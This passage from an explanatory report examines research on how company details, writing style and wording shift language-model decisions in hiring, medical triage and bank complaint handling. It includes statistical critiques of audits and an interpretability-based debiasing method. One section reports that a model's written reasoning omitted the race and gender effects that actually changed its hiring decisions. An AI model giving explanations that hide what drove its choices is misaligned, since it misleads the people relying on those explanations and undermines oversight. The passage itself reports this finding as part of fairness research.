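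Ordinary software tests can also miss such flaws. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that attacks generated code, has a separate category for programs that pass every functional test but can still be exploited. Static analysis catches only some of the flaws. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran manually checked 90 programs in categories where their scanners had found nothing, and 24 were vulnerable. In the community app, someone could have found the worst flaw by opening the admin panel without logging in.

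Finding one flaw would not have shown that the place name contributed to it, because R1 also wrote vulnerable code without a place name in the prompt. The company would have had to run the same tasks with and without the phrase. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% in the rate of vulnerable code in that single comparison, it would have needed about 410 independent answers to each version.

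## Company details added to a hiring prompt

CrowdStrike's system prompts described the customer in a few words. An employer setting up a résumé screener may add much more, such as the company's name, the job's location, a page about its culture and a rule about how selective to be. These details can legitimately change who gets an interview, but they should not make an applicant's race or sex matter more. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models with almost no racial gap under a short prompt developed gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates when the prompt included such details. The gaps favoured Black applicants over White applicants and women over men.

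### The résumé test

The method comes from field experiments in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks started with 120 real résumés from information technology, leaving out the nine longest in some runs. They made several versions of each, changing only the name, email address and pronouns, for example "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)". The model acted as a screening agent and answered "Yes" or "No" on whether to interview each candidate.

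Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph statement of fair hiring principles. The fuller prompt added Meta as the employer, one of three West Coast cities as the location, and text from Meta's careers page.

The table gives averages over the four instructions, calculated from the paper's detailed results. A positive gap means the model accepted more Black applicants than White ones.

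| Model | Racial gap, short prompt (points) | Racial gap, Meta prompt (points) | Accepted, short prompt | Accepted, Meta prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 54% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
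| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

The effect varied by model. Gemma-2 27B hardly changed, while Mistral's gap reached 14.9 points under one of the four instructions. Gender gaps were usually smaller, and Mistral's averaged 6.8 points under the Meta prompt.

The problem persisted in another test, which replaced names and other personal details with membership of a college's alumni network. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B accepted applicants from two historically Black colleges at a rate about 7.6 percentage points higher than applicants from two mostly White universities. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so race may not fully explain the gap.

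### Why the anti-bias instructions did not hold

An anti-bias instruction is only more text in the prompt, and no software enforces it. Karvonen and Marks do not identify why the instructions failed, but their data rule out some simple explanations.

When the researchers deleted Meta's own language about diversity, the gaps stayed about the same size in all three commercial models, which suggests that this language didn't cause them. Gaps also remained under the two of the four instructions that explicitly rejected favouring any group. This is evidence against the explanation that the models took "avoid discrimination" to mean "help disadvantaged groups". No wording worked best for every model. The instruction that forbade discrimination in both directions held Mistral's gap to 4.1 points, but Gemini's was 10.8 points under the same text and 5.4 under another.

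Lower acceptance rates may partly explain the wider gap. A name's small effect matters mostly for applicants near the decision boundary, and a more selective prompt puts more applicants there. If the ratio between the two groups' odds of acceptance had stayed constant as Mistral's acceptance rate fell, its gap would have grown from 1.9 to about 4 points. It grew to 11.6, so the fuller prompt also seems to have strengthened the effect of the names.

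The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked commercial models for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer. (This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet.) Under the Meta prompt, the models accepted 80% to 87% of candidates, and the racial gaps ranged from almost nothing for Gemini to nearly four percentage points for GPT-4o. When the researchers also told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, acceptance rates fell to between 20% and 62%, and the gaps grew to between 4.6 and 7.8 points. Karvonen and Marks call such interactions unpredictable. Although the size of a gap may be hard to predict, employers can expect a lenient test to hide it.

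The published results also lack a useful control, the fuller prompt without an anti-bias instruction, so they cannot show whether the instructions narrowed the gap, widened it or had no effect.

### What the models' reasoning left out

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason at greater length, in a setting where its acceptance rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants. Changing the applicant's identity changed the decision for 63 résumés, and again the reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

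In one example, Claude accepted Tamika Williams, citing "transferable" skills from a government and military career. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, and gave that same background as one reason. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would have little reason to question it. The bias can be seen only by comparing many decisions on matched résumés.

Some of the 63 flips may have been sampling noise, and those would have involved no bias for the model to mention in its reasoning. However, noise would not consistently favour the same groups. The lack of any mention of bias also does not prove that the model deliberately concealed it, because a name can affect the answer without the model producing text about it.

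### Other models and other questions

The direction of these gaps varies by model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on matched applicants for about 6,000 real job postings. The prompts included the company's name and location but no culture statement. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with White-sounding names 2.1 points more often. Later models either favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, or had no reliable gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no reliable gap on race or gender.

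The results also depend on what the model is asked. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for applicants with identical work histories. Average estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in every combination of model and recruiter role. Part of this difference came from wording the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women.

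The job advertisement can also affect scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found that advertisements with words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered female candidates' scores in six small open models. An employer therefore cannot assume that an error will always favour the groups that Karvonen and Marks identified. The study's main test changed the job titles along with the wording, and its prompts stated each candidate's gender.

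### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove information about race and gender inside the model. Earlier research suggests that many concepts each correspond to a direction in the space of a model's token vectors, and that moving a vector along that direction makes the concept stronger or weaker.

To find the direction for race, the researchers ran the model on synthetic decision scenarios with White and Black people. They averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then adjusted for how much each component normally varies and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction u. They found a gender direction the same way.

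A vector's position along u is its dot product with u. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. During screening, the program replaces each vector v with:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the average position is 4 for one group and 2 for the other, the midpoint b is 3. Vectors at positions 4.5 and 1.2 both move to 3. Later calculations can no longer use this direction to tell the applicants apart, but the rest of the vector stays the same. The program does this for every token at every layer. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

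Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining gaps were typically below one point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gap based on colleges, although the researchers had derived the directions from a different dataset. But some individual instructions left larger gaps, which partly cancelled out in the averages. For Gemma-3 12B under the Meta prompt, one instruction left a gap of 5.4 points in favour of women and another left a gap of 3.2 points in favour of men. Some of the variation between instructions may be noise.

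The edits lowered scores on MMLU, an academic test of general ability, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The researchers did not measure whether the edited models still picked the best-qualified applicants.

The edit also changed how many people got interviews. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate under the Meta prompt rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this does not fit Gemma-3 12B well. Its original rates were 48% for White applicants and 59% for Black applicants, so a correction that only closed the gap would have left the overall rate between those figures. Mistral's overall rate fell from 40% to 33%, about the original rate for White applicants, so Black applicants lost interviews and White applicants gained almost none. An employer who uses this method would have to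 reset the hiring threshold afterwards.

The edit can be applied only by those who can change the model's calculations as it runs, such as its developer or a company running an open model on its own computers. Employers who use GPT-4o or Claude through a programming interface, or who buy a finished hiring product, would need the supplier to apply it. The researchers tested the edit only on the four open models. The edit also requires knowing in advance which attributes to neutralise, and an automated search with the same kind of résumés has since found other influences.

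### Short instructions about how to decide

Employers also tell a model how to make a decision, and these instructions might change disparities too. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested this in hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote 48 short profiles with no demographic details and gave each one six kinds of name: White, Black or Hispanic, and male or female. Three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B returned a yes-or-no decision and a score.

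The prompts differed only in an added instruction. One said "Decide directly." Another asked the model to "reason step by step" about qualifications, risks and fit. Others told it to simulate a debate between two reviewers or let it ask for more information. The step-by-step instruction was longer than "Decide directly," and the extra length alone could have changed the results, so the researchers added a control instruction of similar length (107 characters, compared with 101) that did not ask for reasoning.

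Morla and colleagues measured the range between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores and compared it with the range that sampling noise alone would produce. The noise range must also be based on six scores, because the expected range of six random scores is larger than the expected difference between two. For normally distributed noise, these are 2.53 and 1.13 standard deviations, a ratio of about 2.25. In an earlier draft, they compared a range of six with a difference of two, obtained a ratio of 2.4 and mistook it for substantial disparity.

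The table shows the corrected ratios for Claude Haiku, the only Claude model tested under all five instructions. A ratio of 1 means the scores varied no more across names than they would across six identical requests.

| Added instruction | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Control for length | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Reason step by step | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
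| Simulate a panel | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Option to request information | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Neither the request for reasoning nor the extra length made a clear difference. Llama's ratio in lending rose from 0.88 with the panel to 2.40 with the option to request information, but a further test showed no consistent ordering of the groups there.

That test shuffled the name groups within each profile to see how often chance would produce equally large gaps between group averages. Four of the 34 combinations of model, task and instruction, all in hiring, showed small but consistent gaps. In each, White male names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Two of the gaps occurred with "Decide directly" and two with the simulated panel.

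This null result has several limitations. With 24 hiring profiles, the test had a 98% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 66% chance of detecting a moderate one. The control prompt also contained a mild fairness instruction, to apply the criteria "uniformly". The reply format had no space for written reasoning, so the model may have done little of it. Although the benchmark is about agents, every condition was a single request, and no model used a tool. The prompts also contained no company details, so the experiment does not test whether these instructions matter in a context like the Meta prompt.

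### Auditing the prompt that is in use

A common check for discrimination in the United States is the four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. With the short prompt, Mistral accepted White applicants at 98% of the rate for Black applicants, which would have passed the check. With Meta's details, that figure fell to 75%, which would have failed, even though the model, résumés and anti-bias instructions were the same.

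Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, later used profiles from AgentFairBench to audit five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons in hiring, lending and triage showed a statistically reliable difference after correction. They conclude that "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." This also limits their own reassuring result, because they used minimal prompts, much like the ones under which the models Karvonen and Marks tested had looked fair.

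*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) likewise treats readiness for use as something that depends on the whole configured system. The study found little or no name bias in four models, but the output format affected how well a model judged qualifications. Numerical scores generally distinguished stronger from weaker applicants better than pass-or-fail answers did. When a model compared two résumés, their order affected which one it chose. An audit of a model's scores may therefore not apply to a product that ranks applicants.

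A useful audit has to send matched résumés through the complete prompt, including the employer's own text, selection rule and output format. Each résumé should go in a separate request, because when Vohra and Ravikiran put identical applications side by side, the models tied them every time. If changing the name alters the decision in 10% of pairs and the true gap is three percentage points, the audit needs about 870 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Editing the company description can make the result out of date.

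Even a large name-swapping audit can miss differences that come from the rest of the résumé. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed names from real applications and told the models not to judge by race. GPT-4o still gave scores at or above its median to 77% of Asian applicants but only 59% of Native American applicants. The groups may have differed in qualifications, and the researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing screening model. But a name-swapping test could not have found this gap, because the applications the models scored had no names on them.

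## Typos and tone in patients' messages

A patient's writing style is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a job applicant's name, because doctors can learn something from how people describe their symptoms. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models change their medical advice when a message has typos, odd spacing or emotional language but the same clinical facts. The question matters in practice because Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, has deployed GPT-4 to help clinicians write to patients. This study and the later ones on the subject were simulations, and none followed real patients or measured harm.

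### Nine versions of each message

The researchers used 61 cancer cases, in which GPT-4 had written the patient summaries, and 147 health questions that people had posted on a Reddit forum. They left out cases that depend on the patient's sex, such as ovarian cancer. Four models replied to every message three times: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, which its developer built for medicine. Llama-3-8B then read each reply and answered three yes-or-no questions about it:

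- Should the patient manage the condition at home?
- Should the patient visit a clinician?
- Does the patient need a medical resource, such as a laboratory test, a scan or a referral?

The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers measured and subtracted the sampling noise. The table shows what remained for the first question, in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last column includes only cases in which the advice wrongly changed from medical care to self-management, judged against clinicians' answers. Those answers covered 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

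| Edit | How it worked | Advice changed | Wrongly moved to self-management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | Added words like "wow" and "really" | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | Added words like "maybe" and "I think" | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | Exchanged male and female terms | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | Deleted gender markers | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos | Altered 3% of character positions | 7.0 | 1.8 |
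| Exclamation marks | Replaced full stops | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| White space | Added gaps at 1.5% of positions | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | Removed all capitals | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Upper case | Capitalised everything | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Gourabathina and colleagues give overall averages of 7.3 and 4.1 points. Answers to the other two questions changed less, by 2.8 points for visits and 3.2 for resources. Colourful language had the largest effect on all three questions. Typos, in roughly one of every six words, caused the fewest wrongful moves to self-management.

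MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions. That overstates the increase, because the figure counts changes in both directions. Changes towards self-management rose by 4.6 percentage points. If both rates are shares of all cases, as the study's definitions imply, changes away from it rose by about 2.8 points, for a net increase of about 1.8 points. This fits the study's finding that overall accuracy on these cases did not change.

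A supplementary test at temperature 0 provides little evidence about the effect of the edits. The researchers report that 24% of recommendations changed, but their table gives the same figure for the unedited messages.

### How changed advice could delay care

Suppose a patient sends this invented message to a clinic:

> I'm 46. My left calf has been swollen and sore for two days, and walking makes it worse. I flew home from Singapore on Saturday. Should I have it looked at?

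Another patient with the same symptoms writes:

> Oh wow, I'm 46. My left calf has been really swolen and sore for two days, and walking makes it worse! I flew home from Singapore on Saturday. Should I have it looked at?

The second message contains every fact in the first and, if anything, sounds more urgent. A swollen calf after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot. If the clinic's model recommends a visit, a scan that day could find the clot, and the patient could start treatment. If the model recommends rest and a follow-up message in a week, the clot could grow or travel to the lungs in the meantime.

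The harm from a misclassified message depends on the rest of the system. A nurse who reads every draft reply might notice the mistake. But if the software closes messages it classifies as self-management, nobody at the clinic sees the message, and the patient has no reason to think different wording would have led to an appointment.

If 2,000 messages a year resembled the edited ones, the study's average would imply about 82 more cases of patients wrongly told to manage at home. Fewer errors of other kinds would offset these in the accuracy figures, even though a missed clot can kill a patient and an unnecessary visit usually wastes only an hour or two.

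### Women's results and simulated conversations

Editing the messages made advice about whether to visit a clinician worse for women than for men. Recommendations for women changed more often, and the models more often wrongly stopped advising them to go. Advice about self-management changed more for men, but the models still wrongly told more women to stay at home. After the white-space edit, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

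That figure needs checking against the text the models received. In the study's published example of the white-space edit, a woman's message contains the stray word "male" twice. The "gender removed" version of the same case still lists her gender as male. These may be typesetting faults in the paper, but if the models received them, the white-space edit changed the message's wording as well as its spacing.

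The researchers also removed gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and found gaps between the guessed groups. The best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so the groups were poor indicators of patients' actual gender. The groups may instead reflect the kind of illness. Among the cancer cases, for example, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it guessed were female.

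For the conversational tests, the researchers used 1,333 cases from medical examinations and dermatology, and asked the models for a diagnosis instead of triage advice. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient to turn each case into a dialogue. The seven edits that did not involve a patient's tone lowered diagnostic accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in dialogues with several questions and 6.9 points in dialogues with one. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that conversation amplifies the problem, but accuracy also fell by 7.5 points when the models read the original written case, so the drop seems to be larger than in the triage tests because the task changed. Oddly, edits as different as lower-case letters and swapped genders all had nearly the same effect, so something common to all the edited versions may have caused part of the drop.

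### Whether tone is clinical information

Tone can be evidence in medicine, whereas it should not affect what a company owes in a dispute about money. A patient who says they "maybe" have chest pain gives a doctor less definite information than one who says they have it, and distress can itself be a symptom. Some edits also changed more than tone. In one published example, the colourful version changed "Is this a side effect of my treatment" to "Is this really a side effect", which adds a doubt. A change in advice after such an edit is not automatically an error.

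*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares the decisions of four models and 36 medical students on 800 versions of clinical cases. The students recommended self-management about 37% more often than the models. The researchers report that the students' decisions changed less than the models' when gender or style changed. The models were more consistent when GPT-4 had turned a case into a conversation or a summary, though the students may have been right to change their decisions if the new version left out details.

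The finding about gender and style is weaker than it looks. The study used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one. This measure is low when a model gives nearly the same answer to every case, even if edits never change its answers. A model that recommends self-management for 2% of cases and never changes an answer after an edit scores only 0.14 bits. A model that recommends it for half of the cases and changes 10% of its answers, equally in both directions, scores 0.53 bits. The models in this study almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended resources, so their low scores are poor evidence of instability. The study also did not judge whether the decisions were correct.

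*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, makes a better comparison. The researchers recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Three physicians read each version of a case, and none read two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of the three who had read the original. GPT-4o rewrote the messages more lightly than in the first study, adding at most one or two words such as "really" or "I think" to a sentence. The table shows average accuracy over the three triage questions for the Reddit posts.

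| | Original (%) | Colourful (%) | Uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5 | 64.2 | 67.9 |

The physicians' accuracy also fell, by 5.0 points for colourful messages and 2.9 for uncertain ones. Even if that entire drop was a proper response to tone, it would justify only about half of GPT-4o's drop on colourful messages and about a third of its drop on uncertain ones. On colourful messages, however, Llama-3.3-70B and MedGemma lost about as much accuracy as the physicians did.

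The drop in the physicians' scores probably also overstates how much they responded to tone. Their answers to the original messages had helped set the standard, which raised their starting score. Their majority view on self-management changed in 26.5% of cases after colourful rewriting and 22.9% after uncertain rewriting, but it also changed in 23.0% after a gender swap. The researchers had limited the gender swaps to cases where gender should not matter. These swaps covered a wider range of cases, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Still, the most likely reason for most of these changes is that different physicians disagree about who can safely stay at home.

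The researchers also separately analyzed the cases in which the physicians' majority decision had not changed. Averaged over the two tone edits and two gender edits, accuracy on these cases fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek. The physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is little evidence of their consistency, because the cases were selected for an unchanged majority. Two messages may still differ clinically when the majority is unchanged, but most physicians saw no reason to change the decision, so the difference in tone does little to justify the large losses.

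In one of these cases, a cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing. The rewrite changed "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect of treatment. Most of the physicians recommended a visit and a test or referral for both versions. After the rewrite, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, MedGemma and Qwen recommended neither a visit nor a test or referral. In another case, a few hedging words about stomach pain led all five models to recommend a test or referral that the physicians considered unnecessary.

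These errors go in opposite directions, so an operator can't correct them by making the model more cautious. Overall, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often increased that tendency. The 2025 study instead found a drift towards less care, though it explicitly made no prediction about direction. The earlier gender gap mostly did not reappear. Accuracy usually did not differ significantly between female and male patients, except that MedGemma was less accurate for women on visits.

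### Positive and negative questions

GPT-4 and the Llama 3 models in the first study are old, and newer models have also replaced those in the 2026 physician comparison. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments, such as whether a treatment works for a condition and whether it does not. Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries of clinical trials, so the models should have reached the same conclusion about the evidence.

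An LLM judge classified the outcome under treatment in each answer as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when they asked one positive and one negative question. This 4.2-point framing effect was statistically reliable, but sampling noise is the larger problem for a patient, because almost a quarter of the pairs disagreed even when the wording was identical.

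In four-turn conversations, agreement was 78.4% with the same framing and 70.7% with opposite framing. Besides changing the wording, these conversations had the simulated patient cite a friend's experience and online testimonials, and finally announce a decision. A model could therefore err by giving weight to the friend's story, which is a different mistake from misreading "not".

Replacing technical terms with plain language left agreement almost unchanged under both kinds of framing. This may be partly because the model worked from a fixed set of trial summaries. In a product that searches for its own evidence, a patient's choice of words could also affect which studies the model reads.

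### Medical training and examination questions

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) compared models trained on medical text, using rewordings that a clinical expert had audited, and found that the specialised training neither consistently improved nor consistently reduced the stability of their answers. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answer, which makes it harder to pick out unstable cases for human review.

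Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 medical examination questions per condition. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original questions to 93–95% after changes to sentence structure. This is a small decline in old models, though Alkaeed concludes that minor rewording can make models unsafe. Some of the rewording also changed the meaning, as when "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) was replaced with "stethoscope".

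### Irrelevant details in psychiatric records

Text given to a medical model may also include facts irrelevant to the decision. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, created 50 synthetic patients, each with 15 relevant characteristics such as age and current diagnosis. They then added up to 50 irrelevant details, such as eye color or a liking for chocolate, five at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini scored each patient's risk of hospitalisation under four prompts, with five repeats, for a total of 44,000 runs.

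The researchers measured instability as the absolute difference between a patient's average score with the added details and without them. In all four models, the first five details caused the largest single shift. The researchers concluded that even a little extraneous information can matter, and that ordinary records may already contain enough to make the scores unreliable.

Part of that first shift is an artefact of the measure. The starting point has an instability of zero by definition, but any two averages of random runs will differ a little. If a patient's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, two averages of five runs will typically differ by about 0.5 points even if the prompt is identical. The first shift includes all of this noise. Comparing two sets of runs on the original record would have shown how much of the shift the details caused.

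The growth in instability after the first step is better evidence. After correction for multiple comparisons, instability rose with the number of details in 8 of the 16 model-prompt combinations. It rose under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini and under none for Gemini.

The objection about relevance applies here too, since the added details included exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist might well ask about. Some of the weights in the models' explanations are harder to defend. One response raised the risk score by 0.5 for a driving licence, and another lowered it by 0.5 for being bilingual. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached the scores, and some prompts encouraged such weights by requiring the contributions to add up to the total. A clinic can leave favourite foods and driving licences out of a structured form, but it can't keep them out of a message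 that a patient writes.

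## Writing style in consumer complaints

A bank's response to a complaint, unlike a doctor's advice, should not depend on the writer's tone. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested three automated systems on complaints rewritten in different styles with the same facts. The systems awarded money to different groups of writers at nearly the same rate, but two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

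### Thirty-six versions of each complaint

Priest took real complaints from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. Their instructions were to change vocabulary, sentence structure and tone, but to leave every fact, amount, date, allegation and request unchanged.

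Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy such as correcting a record, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each returned a single choice for each version it had written. Jev, a TypeSafe model, judged both sets and returned a probability for each option. Priest set a cut-off on Jev's probability of a monetary remedy so that Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model it was compared with.

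Priest explored 2,000 complaints first and kept another 1,000 as a held-out panel, because a pattern that appears by chance during exploration is unlikely to return in fresh data. Priest also pre-registered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis with a time stamp before creating the new rewrites, and then ran the main analysis once. This prevents a researcher from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results.

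To measure other sources of variation, Priest had Jev judge 1,000 identical texts twice and judge every version under all six orders of the three options. The comparison used total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Moving five percentage points from "no action" to "money" gives a distance of 0.05. The average distances were:

- 0.021 between two judgements of the same text;
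- 0.058 after reversing the order of the options;
- 0.091 between the two models' rewrites in the same style;
- 0.092 between the two models' rewrites in different styles.

The intended style of a rewrite added almost nothing to the effect of rewriting itself. In a fuller breakdown, style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites accounted for 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint, while systematic differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47%. When a customer drafts a complaint with a chatbot, the choice of chatbot may therefore affect Jev's output more than sounding older or better educated does.

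For 15% of texts, Jev's most likely option changed when the options were listed in at least one different order, partly because of sampling noise. A bank that always uses the same order will never notice those changes, but the outcomes still depend on the order arbitrarily chosen by whoever wrote the form.

### Small group gaps and larger individual instability

Complaints written in an older, college-educated or higher-status style received slightly more generous remedies, while the kind of place the style suggested made no detectable difference. Nine of the twelve pre-registered predictions about the direction of these gaps held. On the held-out panel, the largest gap in the rate of monetary remedies was GPT-4o-mini's education gap of 0.47 percentage points. When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, however, GPT-4o-mini's status gap was larger, at 0.84 points.

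GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps were associated mainly with features such as vocabulary, grammar and politeness. The model did not have to identify the writers correctly to produce these gaps. When Priest had it label the writers, it classed 96% of the versions as written by young people and 92% as written by college-educated people.

The next table shows individual instability on the held-out panel. The last column is calculated from the other two.

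| System | Versions awarded money | Pairs with different monetary decisions | Awards lost under another style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev, on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Jev, on GPT-5-mini's rewrites | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

Two randomly chosen versions of the same complaint lead to different monetary decisions 3.8% of the time. In half of those cases, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first version receives money and the second does not. Since 8.6% of versions receive money, a complaint that receives money under one wording would receive none under another randomly chosen wording about 22% of the time. The disagreement rates look low mainly because most complaints receive no money under any wording. GPT-4o-mini made the same monetary decision about all 36 versions for 85.4% of complaints. For the rest, two versions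 differed about a quarter of the time.

Some of this disagreement is sampling noise. When GPT-4o-mini judged identical texts again on a later day, 2.8% of the remedies changed, although some of those changes would have been between no action and a non-monetary remedy. Priest gives no such figure for GPT-5-mini, so that model's higher disagreement may come from more noise instead of greater sensitivity to wording. Either problem can cost a customer a refund, but an engineer needs to know which one to fix.

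Priest calculated the size of the monetary gaps and the disagreement rates after seeing the main results. These figures are estimates from fresh complaints and do not test a prediction.

### What an audit of averages misses

Suppose a bank used GPT-4o-mini to decide 100,000 complaints written in a high-school style, then had it decide the same complaints rewritten in a college style. With the 0.47-point gap, the college-style versions would receive 470 more monetary awards. If the average disagreement of 3.8% applied to this pair of styles, 3,800 decisions would change, with about 2,135 customers gaining an award and 1,665 losing one. Across the three systems, between 2,600 and 6,300 decisions would change.

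This conversion assumes that the bank's complaints resemble Priest's sample, that real customers' writing styles differ about as much as the synthetic ones, and that no employee reviews the decisions. It counts changed decisions rather than errors because Priest had no independent record of the correct remedy for each complaint.

Successful complaints to the CFPB led to an average payout of $1,470, according to a study abstract quoted in Ballard Spahr's *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025). At that average, the customers who gained an award would receive about $3.1 million, and those who lost one would miss out on about $2.4 million. The bank's total payouts would rise by only $0.7 million, so little of the change would show in its accounts.

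A fairness audit that compares average rates would also show only the net difference. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to complaints written in high-school styles at 94.7% of the rate for college styles, which would easily pass the four-fifths rule used in hiring.

A bank that gave money to a random 8.6% of complaints would also pass a comparison of group averages, because every group would have the same expected rate. But two random draws for the same complaint would disagree 15.7% of the time (2 × 0.086 × 0.914). GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate is about a quarter of that. Auditors still need the averages, because a perfectly stable system can consistently pay one group less. Priest recommends reporting group gaps and individual instability separately.

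### Whether the rewrites kept the facts

If a rewrite changed a fact, a different remedy might have been correct. Priest had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compare all 36 versions of 40 complaints with the originals and flag any factual change that could reasonably affect the decision. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the rewrites, and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. Most of the changes concerned amounts, certainty, responsibility or events.

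These rates are high enough that altered facts could explain much of the disagreement. Priest therefore excluded every version that either auditor had flagged or whose dollar amounts did not match. GPT-4o-mini still made different monetary decisions in 4.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 5.0% of all pairs from the same complaints. Jev's rate fell from 3.3% to 3.0%, though the confidence interval is consistent with a reduction of up to 45%. The gaps between groups hardly changed.

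The two auditors agreed little better than chance about which of the ordinary rewrites had changed a fact (Cohen's kappa was 0.16). Both had caught at least 98% of the complaints that Priest had deliberately altered, but those alterations were blatant. The screen probably missed some altered facts, so the disagreement rates somewhat overstate how often the systems treated the same facts differently. This casts more doubt on the exact rates than on the existence of the instability.

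### Real writers and human complaint handlers

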